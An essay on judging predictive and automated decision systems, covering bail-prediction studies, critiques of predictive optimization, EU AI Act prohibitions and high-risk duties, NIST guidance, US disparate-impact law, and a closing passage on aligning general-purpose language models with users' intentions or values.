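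Another risk is certifying the wrong thing. An article on medical AI with the same main title as Kelp and Simion's, *Trustworthy AI*, criticizes the Commission's expert group for never making clear whether the public should trust the technology or the system of people and rules that manages it. It compares this to confusing trust in a prison system with trust in a prisoner. It argues that most people should be able to trust the regulation of AI and get on with their lives, while those who deploy or regulate the technology should keep questioning it.

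The article also gives a reason to be careful with purely functional certificates. An error rate measures how often a system is wrong but not how bizarre its mistakes are, so two systems with the same rate may deserve different amounts of confidence. Image-recognition systems have made mistakes that no person would make, such as identifying an obvious panda as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence after researchers had altered the picture in ways that people could hardly see. Suppose that an oncologist is right about 950 patients in every 1,000 and a machine is right about 990. When the two disagree, the machine could be making a bizarre mistake despite its better record. That possibility doesn't show that the oncologist is right, since such mistakes may be rare enough to be worth risking. But a certificate should include the kinds of errors a system makes as well as how often it makes them.

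Certificates would mislead fewer people if they had to name the task a system is trustworthy at. Kelp and Simion's theory supports this, because it holds that a system is primarily trustworthy at a particular task. The computer therapist's certificate would then read "trustworthy at keeping patients talking", and patients who saw it would probably look for another therapist.

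## Is it enough that a system decides better than the people it replaces?

City officials deciding whether to use an algorithm to predict who will miss a court date would want to know whether it predicts better than the judges who already do this. A certificate that the algorithm is trustworthy at the task would not be enough to decide. Defenders of automation think the comparison with judges should usually settle the matter.

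Their case starts from the fact that somebody has to decide, with or without the system, and that people often decide badly. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* lists hunches, unconscious prejudices and even the results of the decider's favourite football team among the things that can sway a decision. It concludes that better-informed and more consistent decisions are hard to see as a change for the worse. Suppose a system and an official pursue the same purpose, and the system makes fewer mistakes without doing more harm of any other kind. Keeping the official would then make some people suffer avoidable mistakes. The system may still be wrong or biased at times, but that doesn't justify keeping an official who is wrong more often and at least as biased. St George's is not a counterexample, because the school checked only whether its program agreed with the panel,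 not whether it chose better.

### What New York's judges missed

The best-known evidence for this argument comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail in New York City. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court.

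In a 2017 working paper, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe data on 758,027 people arrested between 2008 and 2013. They used defendants' files, including the current charge and criminal record, to train a model to predict who would fail to appear in court. For convenience they call failing to appear a "crime", so the reductions in crime that made the study famous are reductions in missed court dates.

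Comparing the model with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with gang tattoos. If judges know that a tattoo signals high risk and jail every young defendant who has one, only young defendants without tattoos will have recorded outcomes. A model trained on these records will underestimate the risk that young defendants pose.

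One solution was to compare strict judges with lenient ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so both kinds see similar defendants. Strict judges picked their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk, rather than jailing the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge would release. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter ones jailed an additional 13.0 percent of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 percent. Jailing people in order of the model's predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an additional 6.3 percent in jail. This result does not depend on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released, because it only involves jailing people whom lenient judges had released.

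Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated letting the model make every decision. To do so, they had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files.

| For every 1,000 defendants | Judges | Model, jailing as many people | Model, allowing as many missed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| In jail | 264 | 264 | 154 |
| Released and missed court | 113 | 85 | 113 |

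The model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more missed dates. Under the worst-case assumption that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court, the gains shrank to roughly 14 and 19 percent. In a national sample of 151,461 felony defendants, which counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, the gains were 18.8 and 24.5 percent.

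The judges performed poorly partly because they were inconsistent. A second model, which predicted the judges' decisions, did better than the judges and achieved about half the improvement of the first model. Goldberg had found the same with the psychologists he studied.

### What else judges might want

The simulation counts only missed court dates and people in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues worried that judges might also care about other things, and that the model might look better only because nobody had measured what it did worse. They call this *omitted payoff bias*.

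Let $c$ be the number of missed court dates, $d$ the number of people in jail and $m$ some other harm, such as the number of defendants who lose their jobs. If a court gives these the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the total harm is $\alpha c + \beta d + \gamma m$. When the model and the judges jail equally many people, the model does less harm only if

$$\alpha\,(c_{\text{judges}} - c_{\text{model}}) > \gamma\,(m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{judges}}).$$

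The study shows that the left side is positive, but a court cannot compare it with the right side until someone measures $m$.

Judges might care about more than missed court dates, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked the other outcomes they could measure. The model would have reduced re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery, which judges might care about most, by 13.3 percent. Minorities would have made up 90.1 percent of the people jailed under the model, compared with 88.9 percent under the judges. A version that jailed no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had was almost as good as the original model at preventing missed court dates.

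Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs or families, so they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those eight changed their decisions to fit the guidelines more closely. The researchers reason that judges who were already balancing all their goals well would have ignored the guidelines. This is weak evidence, because a judge may also follow official guidelines to avoid blame.

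The worry about omitted payoffs is partly about what bail is for. A judge might release a risky 19-year-old because she thinks young people are less to blame for what they do. Narayanan cites evidence that judges often override risk scores for such moral reasons. If the defendant misses court, the study counts her decision as a bad prediction, but she may have predicted correctly and had a different goal. A defender of the model can reply that New York law gave judges one goal and that they had no right to add their own. That is a good reply to the judge, but the case for the model then depends on whether the law had the right goal.

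The study also leaves open how many people a court should jail. Kleinberg and colleagues say this depends on society's preferences, and that the model would improve on the judges whatever those preferences were. But if Stevenson and Mayson are right that no existing tool can identify people whose detention would be justified, a court that jails 264 people out of 1,000 is jailing far too many, even if a model picks them better than judges do.

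### From the simulation to the courtroom

Courts usually give predictions to judges and let them decide, so the real gains depend on how judges use the predictions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. For each judge, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release while releasing the same number of people.

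Overrides increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent could have done better by flipping a coin to decide when to override. This evidence from judges doing their normal work strongly supports the comparative case.

But 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm, in both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Forbidding overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' worse. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the best judges and, where that fails, limiting the discretion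 of the worst.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reviews mixed evidence from other places. After Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, they released more people without money bail. One analysis found that the increase was 25 percent smaller for Black defendants than for White defendants, even after adjusting for differences between judges. The Kentucky research that Narayanan cites found similar increases for both groups within each county, but it measured how many people were released without measuring whether they had to pay.

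Results in education and employment services vary too. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advisers who used data to decide which students needed help raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out seems to have had little or no effect. In another trial, employment caseworkers mostly ignored a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker.

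### Seven flaws

Wang and colleagues think we should expect disappointing results from predictive optimization. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications, and chose eight that were widespread, well documented and important in people's lives. The eight predict re-arrest, child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of college, loan repayment, suicide risk, healthcare costs and life-insurance risk. According to a summary of the project, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, the team also read over 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems and selected seven criticisms.

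| Flaw | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a remedy | A forecast does not show which action would help | One student may be about to leave college because of poor grades and another because of a move to a different city, but extra teaching helps only the first |
| Wrong target | The recorded outcome differs from what matters | A hiring tool may judge tutors by their clients' ratings, which can reflect prejudice |
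| Changed conditions | The training data come from different people or places | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so the tool leads courts to jail too many people |
| Limits to prediction | Chance and unrecorded facts affect people's lives | A formula with two facts about each defendant did almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
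| Unequal errors | When an outcome is more common in one group, no realistic tool can equalise every kind of error | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after critics found racial bias in a similar one |
| Decisions that are hard to contest | Explaining and correcting decisions takes the staff time that automation is supposed to save | A glitch gave some families the wrong child-welfare risk scores, and they could not object because they did not know |
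| Gaming, or Goodhart's law | People change their behaviour to get a better score | A proposal to give kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life would have rewarded people for letting their kidneys fail young |

Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws come from the way developers build such systems, so new applications will probably have them too. Their evidence is uneven. They checked each of the eight systems for all seven flaws, and in their 2023 draft they class the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 cases, including all seven for the life-insurance tool. They plausibly blame this partly on companies' secrecy, but secrecy does not show that a product has a particular flaw.

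*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. This undermines the claim that COMPAS is much better than people. But the result may not apply to judges, because the volunteers read brief summaries of selected facts, while judges see the whole person and much that is irrelevant. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that the extra information makes most judges' decisions worse.

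### Failing by whose standards?

In *internal criticism*, a critic accepts the goals that a system's makers claim for it and argues that the system does not achieve them. In *external criticism*, the critic argues that these are the wrong goals, or that achieving them is not enough.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a county in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment, has attracted both internal and external criticism. The internal criticism came from its developers, who had compared its accuracy to that of a mammogram. They later found that they had overestimated the tool's accuracy because of "data leakage", meaning a model had access during development to information it should not have had. An external critic could say that the county should be helping poor families instead of ranking them by how suspicious they look, and making the tool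 more accurate would not address that objection.

Wang and colleagues deliberately keep to internal criticism because they think a manager can dismiss a call to redesign the child-welfare system as beyond the office's control, but can less easily dismiss evidence that the office's own software fails to do what was promised. For the same reason, they leave out demands to overhaul criminal justice, although they consider such reforms more important than better algorithms.

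Wang and colleagues called this kind of system "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2022 abstract, but in their 2024 abstract they wrote instead that it fails "on its own terms." The change need not be a retreat from an external criticism to an internal one, because their 2023 draft contains both phrases and explains how they fit together. The public accepted these systems because their makers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so keeping those promises is a minimum condition for legitimacy. A system that breaks them is illegitimate, but one that keeps them may be illegitimate too, and showing that requires an external argument.

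Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue that predictions used to distribute social goods must be able to serve as public reasons, which are reasons that people with different outlooks can accept as a plausible basis for action. Even a strong correlation can fail this test. Suppose people who apply for loans at night are less likely to repay them. A public lender that rejected someone for this could point to the data, but the applicant could reasonably ask why the time she applied should matter.

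### If the predictions were right

Wang and colleagues imagine a state called West Dakota that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects 15 percent fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10 percent more teenagers with licences. But the model works less well than expected, families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and other teenagers bully those who fail.

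If the model predicted every accident correctly, three of the seven flaws would disappear. Limits to prediction and changed conditions would no longer cause errors, and the model could not make more errors about one group than another. Teenagers would also have less to contest, although they might still want to know why they had failed.

The other flaws can remain even when the forecasts are perfect. If the state trained the model on speeding tickets because accidents are rare, it would learn from a perfect forecast who will get tickets rather than who will have accidents. Even a perfect forecast of accidents would not show which teenagers would become safe with ten more lessons. Poorer neighbourhoods might still have fewer young drivers, and parents would still not know when their children could drive themselves to school.

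Age limits are crude and stop many careful 15-year-olds from driving, and the model might be worth using if it prevented enough deaths. But under an age limit, everybody waits equally long and knows the date in advance. A state that counts only accidents and licences would not notice the loss of these benefits.

Nobody is close to predicting individual lives this well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that Liu and colleagues discuss, researchers used detailed survey data to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades. Complex models did about as well as simple ones that used a few facts. Later interviews with the families showed how much depended on things the survey had not recorded. Better methods cannot recover information that is missing from the data. Richer data might help, but collecting it would mean watching families more closely.

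### The umbrella and the drug

Liu and colleagues, four of whom also wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that introducing a predictive system is a change of policy and should be judged as one. In their examples, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because an umbrella works for everyone and does not affect the weather. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with and without it, and a forecast that the patient will get worse does not show that the drug would help.

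Many public services resemble the drug more than the umbrella. Let $Y(0)$ be 1 if a defendant would miss court without help and 0 otherwise, and let $Y(1)$ be the same with help, such as a reminder. Risk tools rank people with characteristics $X$ by $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, their risk without help. To prevent the most missed dates, a court should rank them by

$$E[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X],$$

the reduction in risk that help would bring. Suppose a reminder would reduce Carla's risk from 60 to 55 percent and David's from 30 to 10 percent. A risk tool would send the reminder to Carla, but sending it to David would do four times as much good.

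In practice, ranking people by need can give very different results from ranking them by how much they would benefit from help. An American programme required unemployed people to attend training if a model predicted that they would claim benefits for a long time. Liu and colleagues report that these predictions were generally unrelated to how much the training helped. They acknowledge that an agency may still want to put the neediest people first for moral reasons. In that case, the agency should say so instead of assuming that this is also the most effective policy.

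Bail is a mixed case. Jail resembles the umbrella in that it prevents a missed court date whoever the defendant is, so predicting who would otherwise miss court is enough to identify whose absence jail would prevent. This made bail a sensible choice for Kleinberg and colleagues' study. But carrying an umbrella unnecessarily inconveniences the person who chose to carry it, whereas jailing someone unnecessarily harms the defendant rather than the court that made the decision. Courts also have options other than jail and release. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reminding defendants of their court dates makes them more likely to appear. A simulation that compares two ways of deciding whom to jail cannot show whether reminders would have been better than either.

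Judging the policy therefore makes the comparison more demanding, because a city has to ask whether the system would do more good than anything else it could buy with the same money. Liu and colleagues describe research, including a study of unemployment in Germany, which suggests that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than choosing the recipients more accurately. Someone still has to decide what counts as good, since an evaluation can measure whether a policy reduces missed court dates, but not whether the reduction is worth a given number of nights in jail.

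### Who should have to prove what?

On their project page, Wang and colleagues say that people should treat any use of predictive optimization as illegitimate unless its developer explains how it avoids the seven flaws. At present, campaigners usually have to prove that a system does harm, often without access to its data. Wang and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof to developers and the organisations that use their systems, and they provide 27 questions for them to answer.

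The presumption can be overcome, and it is stronger when the stakes are higher. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements has little to justify. A court that uses predictions has much more to justify, because a defendant cannot choose another court and may be jailed.

Defenders of prediction can reply that human decision-makers would fail the same test. Judges also work with imperfect measures, make more mistakes about some groups than others, and respond to defendants who know how to impress them. Judges' reasons are often hard to examine. If every flawed decision-maker is illegitimate by default, a judge working alone has no better claim to decide than a judge with an algorithm.

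A related reply is that waiting for proof also harms people. Kleinberg and colleagues' main estimate is that the model would have jailed about 110 fewer people in every 1,000 than New York's judges did, without increasing missed court dates. A presumption against the model protects defendants from its mistakes, but it also leaves those 110 people in jail while the developers answer questions.

Both replies are good, and Wang and colleagues partly accept them. They say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including doing without it, either has the same shortcomings or causes other serious harms. So the performance of human judges matters on their view, but the developer has to make the comparison and include alternatives besides the existing staff. This seems fair, since the developer knows most about the system. For a system that could release people from jail, though,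 a court should be able to meet this burden with a short trial of the system, without having to wait for years.

Some defenders also deny that prediction and intervention differ so often. In 2015 Kleinberg and other colleagues argued that many policy problems are like the umbrella, with hip and knee replacements as their main example. A patient who dies soon after the operation suffers its pain but gets little of its benefit, so doctors could use predicted mortality to decide who should have one. Kleinberg and his colleagues estimated that giving the riskiest 10 percent of operations to healthier patients would avoid 10,512 futile ones, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

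Wang and colleagues object that this denies surgery to almost four people for each futile operation it avoids. They add that the model ignores how much each patient wants the operation and would benefit from it. Their first objection is incomplete, because the operations would go to other people, fewer of whom would die. The second is stronger, because a patient in severe pain might accept a high risk of dying within a year, and a healthier patient who hardly needs a new hip might not miss it. Wang and colleagues say they would object less to a version that moved only the riskiest 1 percent of operations to other patients.

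Rules that people can understand are another alternative to prediction. When Covid vaccines were scarce, the United States gave priority to broad groups, including health workers and older people, rather than ranking individuals by a model's estimate of their risk of dying. Wang and colleagues approve, because people could argue about the order, work out when their turn would come and reward health workers for their courage. But a ranking by predicted risk might have saved more lives. Whether the simpler rule was better depends partly on how many more, which Wang and colleagues do not estimate.

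## How do laws and standards judge a system's intended purpose?

Wang and colleagues want developers to justify a predictive system before anyone relies on it. European law will soon require makers of high-risk systems to do something similar, and it already bans some uses of AI no matter how well the system works. The United States has no general equivalent, but an employer there may have to defend a selection tool in court.

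### What Europe bans

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its *provider* intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name. Regulators look for the purpose in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A landlord's private reasons for buying a tenant-screening model therefore don't count, unless he had it built for himself. The same article defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so performance in the Act means fitness for task.

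Article 5 bans certain practices. The original eight bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three of the eight cover uses already mentioned.

| Banned use | When the ban applies | A similar use that it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | A score rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context | A lender's check of an applicant's finances |
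| Predicting who will commit a crime | The prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits | Software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime |
| Inferring emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data | The people are at work or in education | The same software used for medical or safety reasons, or on a shop's customers |

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the banned practices as ones that "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and EU values". But most of the bans apply to a purpose only in combination with a particular method or setting. Police may try to predict crime if they have other evidence, and a shop may study its customers' moods but not its cashiers'.

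The EU AI Act's preamble objects to emotion recognition partly because the science is unreliable and partly because employers and schools have so much power over the people they watch. A detector that worked perfectly would remove the first objection but make the second more serious, since employees could no longer hide annoyance from their managers.

### Welfare fraud as a hard case

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, apply the ban on social scoring to welfare. An agency might use AI to estimate how likely recipients of household allowances are to be committing fraud. The guidelines treat this as social scoring if the estimate draws on facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality, behaviour on social media or performance at work. The agency may use relevant data it collected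 lawfully, because checking that benefits go to the right people is a legitimate aim.

Both versions of the system have the same purpose but use different data. Amsterdam ended its Smart Check pilot before the ban existed, but a city building a similar system today could probably satisfy this part of the test by using only information relevant to eligibility.

The city would still have to show that its treatment of people was neither unjustified nor disproportionate. This requirement is closer to the objection of Amsterdam's Participation Council, which thought it excessive to score every applicant when fraud was so rare. However, the Act compares the treatment with the person's own behaviour and its seriousness, not with the city's fraud rate. The council would have to argue that an unannounced visit is unjustified for someone who has done nothing wrong, and the city would answer that it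 has to investigate to find out who has done wrong.

The guidelines cannot settle such an argument. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that they are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires assessing each case individually.

### The bans added in 2026

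The European Commission has to review the list of bans every year. When it consulted member states in 2025, most of those at the meeting saw no need for changes, mainly because they had little experience of the existing bans. One member state suggested banning AI intended to create or distribute malware, but the Commission thought other laws probably covered this.

The European Parliament and EU member states added two bans to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The bans cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both apply from 2 December 2026. According to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, they also cover systems already on the market.

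Under the new bans, a provider breaks the law if making such images is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this. A provider therefore cannot avoid the bans by describing an app that undresses people as a photo editor. The rule for deployers is narrower and covers only those who use a system to make the banned material. A designer who makes posters with a badly protected image generator does not break the law, although the generator's provider may.

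This goes further than most of the original list, though the list's ban on manipulative AI already covered systems that have the *effect* of seriously distorting people's behaviour, as well as systems built to do so.

### Duties that depend on the declared purpose

The Act permits many other sensitive uses but classes them as high-risk. Its list includes choosing job applicants, marking exams, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. Private letting is not on the list, so the duties for high-risk systems would probably not apply to the fictional landlord's suitability score unless the software company sold it as a credit check.

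For systems on the list, the technical duties depend on the purpose the provider declares. In the European Commission's current text of the Act, *Article 9* requires providers to identify the risks a system poses when used as intended and to evaluate those that could arise from foreseeable misuse. They must also test the system against measures and thresholds that are set in advance and suit its purpose. *Article 10* requires data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for that purpose. Article 15, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions.

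These duties would catch many of the faults described earlier. Providers must examine their data for bias and state their assumptions about what the data measure. A hospital supplier that used cost as a measure of need would have to record that assumption, and an inspector could then question it.

But the results depend on the stated purpose, as they did with the landlord's model. If a company says that a model trained on a firm's past hiring decisions finds good workers, it has to explain why those decisions are a good guide. If it says only that the model picks the people the firm's managers would have picked, agreement with the managers properly measures its performance. The company must still look for illegal bias, but it does not have to show that the managers chose well.

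Article 9 is also limited to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or better technical information. Suppose a system ranks warehouse staff by productivity every hour, and being ranked makes them miserable. If a better model would make them just as miserable, the harm comes from the purpose, and the article arguably does not cover it. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify by whom. In practice the provider judges first, because most providers of systems on the list certify their own compliance. Providers also benefit because regulators presume a system complies if it follows official European standards, as Smuha discusses in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

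Public bodies that deploy a high-risk system, and some private deployers such as lenders, must also assess in advance how their use of it could affect people's fundamental rights. They have to describe whom the use will affect, what could go wrong and what they will do about it, but they don't have to show that the use is worthwhile.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely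 if it was on the market before 2 December 2027.

### Voluntary standards

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the Commission's expert group on AI before the Act, require a system to be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life. All three are necessary, so a robust system with an unethical purpose is not trustworthy. This definition of trustworthiness is moralised, whether or not philosophers decide that the word should be defined that way. The guidelines also say that developers who cannot find an ethically acceptable trade-off between conflicting values should not go ahead with the system in that form.

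The group was less willing to name unacceptable purposes. Thomas Metzinger, a member who called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", had helped draft a list of "red lines" that included state scoring of citizens. By his account, other members insisted on softening these into "critical concerns". Five years later the EU made social scoring illegal.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Manage 1.1 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for organisations to determine whether a system achieves its intended purposes and whether they should continue developing or using it. These questions are separate, so an organisation can find that a system achieves its purposes and still decide to stop developing or using it. Organisations are also supposed to consider the second question earlier, in an initial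 "go/no-go" decision before they build or deploy anything.

The explanatory notes in NIST's *Manage* add that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem, and suggest considering non-automated methods. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST makes everyone involved in an AI system jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose.

NIST gives organisations little help in deciding when to reject a system's intended purpose. Under its framework, they weigh the system's risks against its benefits, using a risk tolerance they set themselves. A company whose video recommender promotes conspiracy theories could consult outsiders, record the harm, decide that the advertising revenue is worth it, and still have followed the framework. Under the European guidelines, developers should respect human autonomy and consider effects on society and democracy,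 which would give the company's critics more grounds to object. But those principles are vague, and a company could ignore them without penalty. NIST is now revising its framework.

### Job-related, necessary and the best available

American employment law tests selection tools in a third way. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina power company that required a high-school diploma or passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. In that state, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had been hired before the rule were doing the same jobs well. The Court held that the requirements were illegal, regardless of whether the company meant to discriminate, because it had not shown that they were related to the work.

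Congress wrote this approach into statute in 1991. A case has up to three steps.

1. The worker shows that a selection practice has a *disparate impact*, meaning that it excludes one group much more than another.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

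Suppose a call centre uses a model to predict which applicants will stay for a year. The centre invites 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women to interview, so women's rate is 60 percent of men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 introduced a rule of thumb that a ratio below 80 percent is evidence of disparate impact. The employer replies that training new staff is expensive and that 80 percent of the recruits the model predicts will stay do so for a year, compared with 60 percent of other recruits. That might well satisfy the second step.

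The applicants' expert then finds that the model penalises gaps in employment, which women more often have because of childcare. A new version without this penalty invites 48 men and 41 women, which raises the ratio to 85 percent. Of its choices, 79 percent stay. An employer who insisted on the old version would probably lose, even though it worked and was slightly better at its task.

St George's program would have had trouble at the second step, because the school would have had to show that the panel's preferences were related to being a good medical student, not just that the program agreed with the panel. The third step is more demanding than anything in Articles 9, 10 and 15, since it compares a system with its alternatives as well as its stated aim. It suits machine learning well, because a developer can often train several models that are about equally accurate but reject different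 people. But finding those models usually requires access to the employer's data.

Whether the employer's business is a good one matters little under this law. A debt collector could defend a test that selects ruthless staff by showing that ruthless people collect more debt. But under the 1991 statute, an employer cannot use business necessity to defend *intentional* discrimination, so a tool whose purpose is to keep women out is illegal however profitable it is.

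The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the part of this law that concerns effects. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In it, he argued that fear of being sued for unequal results pushes employers to hire by race, which is itself discrimination. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination, told staff in an internal memo to close by the end of the month any complaints based only on disparate impact.

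An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue on their own. Derek Mobley, who says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, is suing Workday. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him invite other applicants over 40 across the country to join his age-discrimination claim. Most rejected applicants cannot bring a case like this because they don't know which software rejected them or how other applicants fared. Without an agency to investigate, disparate impact will be much harder to prove.

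### Who writes the test?

The main criticism of the European approach is that the provider chooses the system's purpose, which determines what counts as good performance and whether the strictest duties apply, and then usually assesses its own compliance. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the idea of intended purpose to EU product safety law. The idea works well for a ladder, because the person at risk is usually the one who chose to use it. It works less well for a hiring tool, because the provider agrees the purpose with employers while applicants bear the consequences.

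The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), advises providers to draft their marketing, contracts and instructions carefully and to avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system. It also reports that, under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of a system's intended purpose.

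The same draft limits how providers can avoid the high-risk classification. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) quotes a passage under which "merely asserting" in the terms of service that high-risk uses are excluded is not enough if the rest of the presentation promotes them. If a provider markets a system as useful for almost anything without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, the system is classified as high-risk. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, adding a human reviewer does not avoid the classification either, because it does not change what the system is for. These rules stop providers from hiding a system's purpose, but they do not require anyone to defend a purpose that the provider states openly.

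Defenders can reply that regulators need a stated purpose to judge a system against. Nobody can say whether a sepsis tool that catches a third of cases is good enough without knowing whether it is supposed to replace a doctor's judgement or supplement it. A company also has to know what the law requires before it spends years building a product. If officials in 27 countries could each reject a system because they disliked its purpose, the same product might be legal in Portugal and illegal in Austria, and small companies would suffer most because they cannot afford to guess wrong. On this view, legislators should ban the worst purposes by name and let companies choose any other purpose, provided they prove that their products work.

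This is a good argument against letting inspectors act on their moral instincts, but a weaker one against asking companies for reasons. For more than 50 years, American courts have examined case by case whether selection practices are necessary. Employers complain about the uncertainty, and the executive order supports their complaint, but employers still test applicants. The EU's bans also use words such as "unjustified" and "disproportionate", which no provider can apply mechanically.

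The Act also allows some case-by-case review. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or certain other public interests, national authorities must order the company responsible to deal with the danger. An authority could in principle use this against a system whose only fault is its purpose. It will have few chances to do so before December 2027, because the high-risk requirements do not apply to the listed systems until then.

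## Who decides which purposes are acceptable?

An inspector can check a sepsis tool against its declared purpose. A large language model such as Claude or ChatGPT is a *general-purpose* system. Its developer trains it to help with a wide range of tasks, and each user gives it a purpose by typing a request. The developer and the law limit what users may do with it, but within those limits nobody has declared in advance what the system is for.

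The fictional landlord can now paste an application into a chatbot and ask for a polite letter of refusal, without needing a software company to copy his decisions. An honest landlord with one flat and 20 applicants needs the same letter, so the developer can't tell from the request which landlord is keeping out large families. Rules for tenant-screening software would also be hard to apply, because the chatbot does this job only when someone asks it to.

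### Obeying the user and serving everyone else

Developers often say they want to *align* a model, meaning to make it do what people want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things this could mean. Suppose the landlord asks a model to pick his next tenant.

| What the model follows | What it would do for the landlord |
|---|---|
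| Instructions | Exactly what he typed, even if he worded it badly |
| Expressed intentions | What he meant by the request |
| Revealed preferences | Reject large families, as his past decisions suggest he would like |
| Informed preferences | Pick the tenant he would want if he were rational and knew, for example, that large families pay just as reliably |
| Interests | Pick the tenant who is best for him, whatever he wants |
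| Values | Pick a tenant in a way that is morally right, as individuals or society define it |

Only the last row requires the model to consider the families for their own sake. Better information might change the landlord's mind, but if he dislikes children, he could know all the facts and still want to refuse the families.

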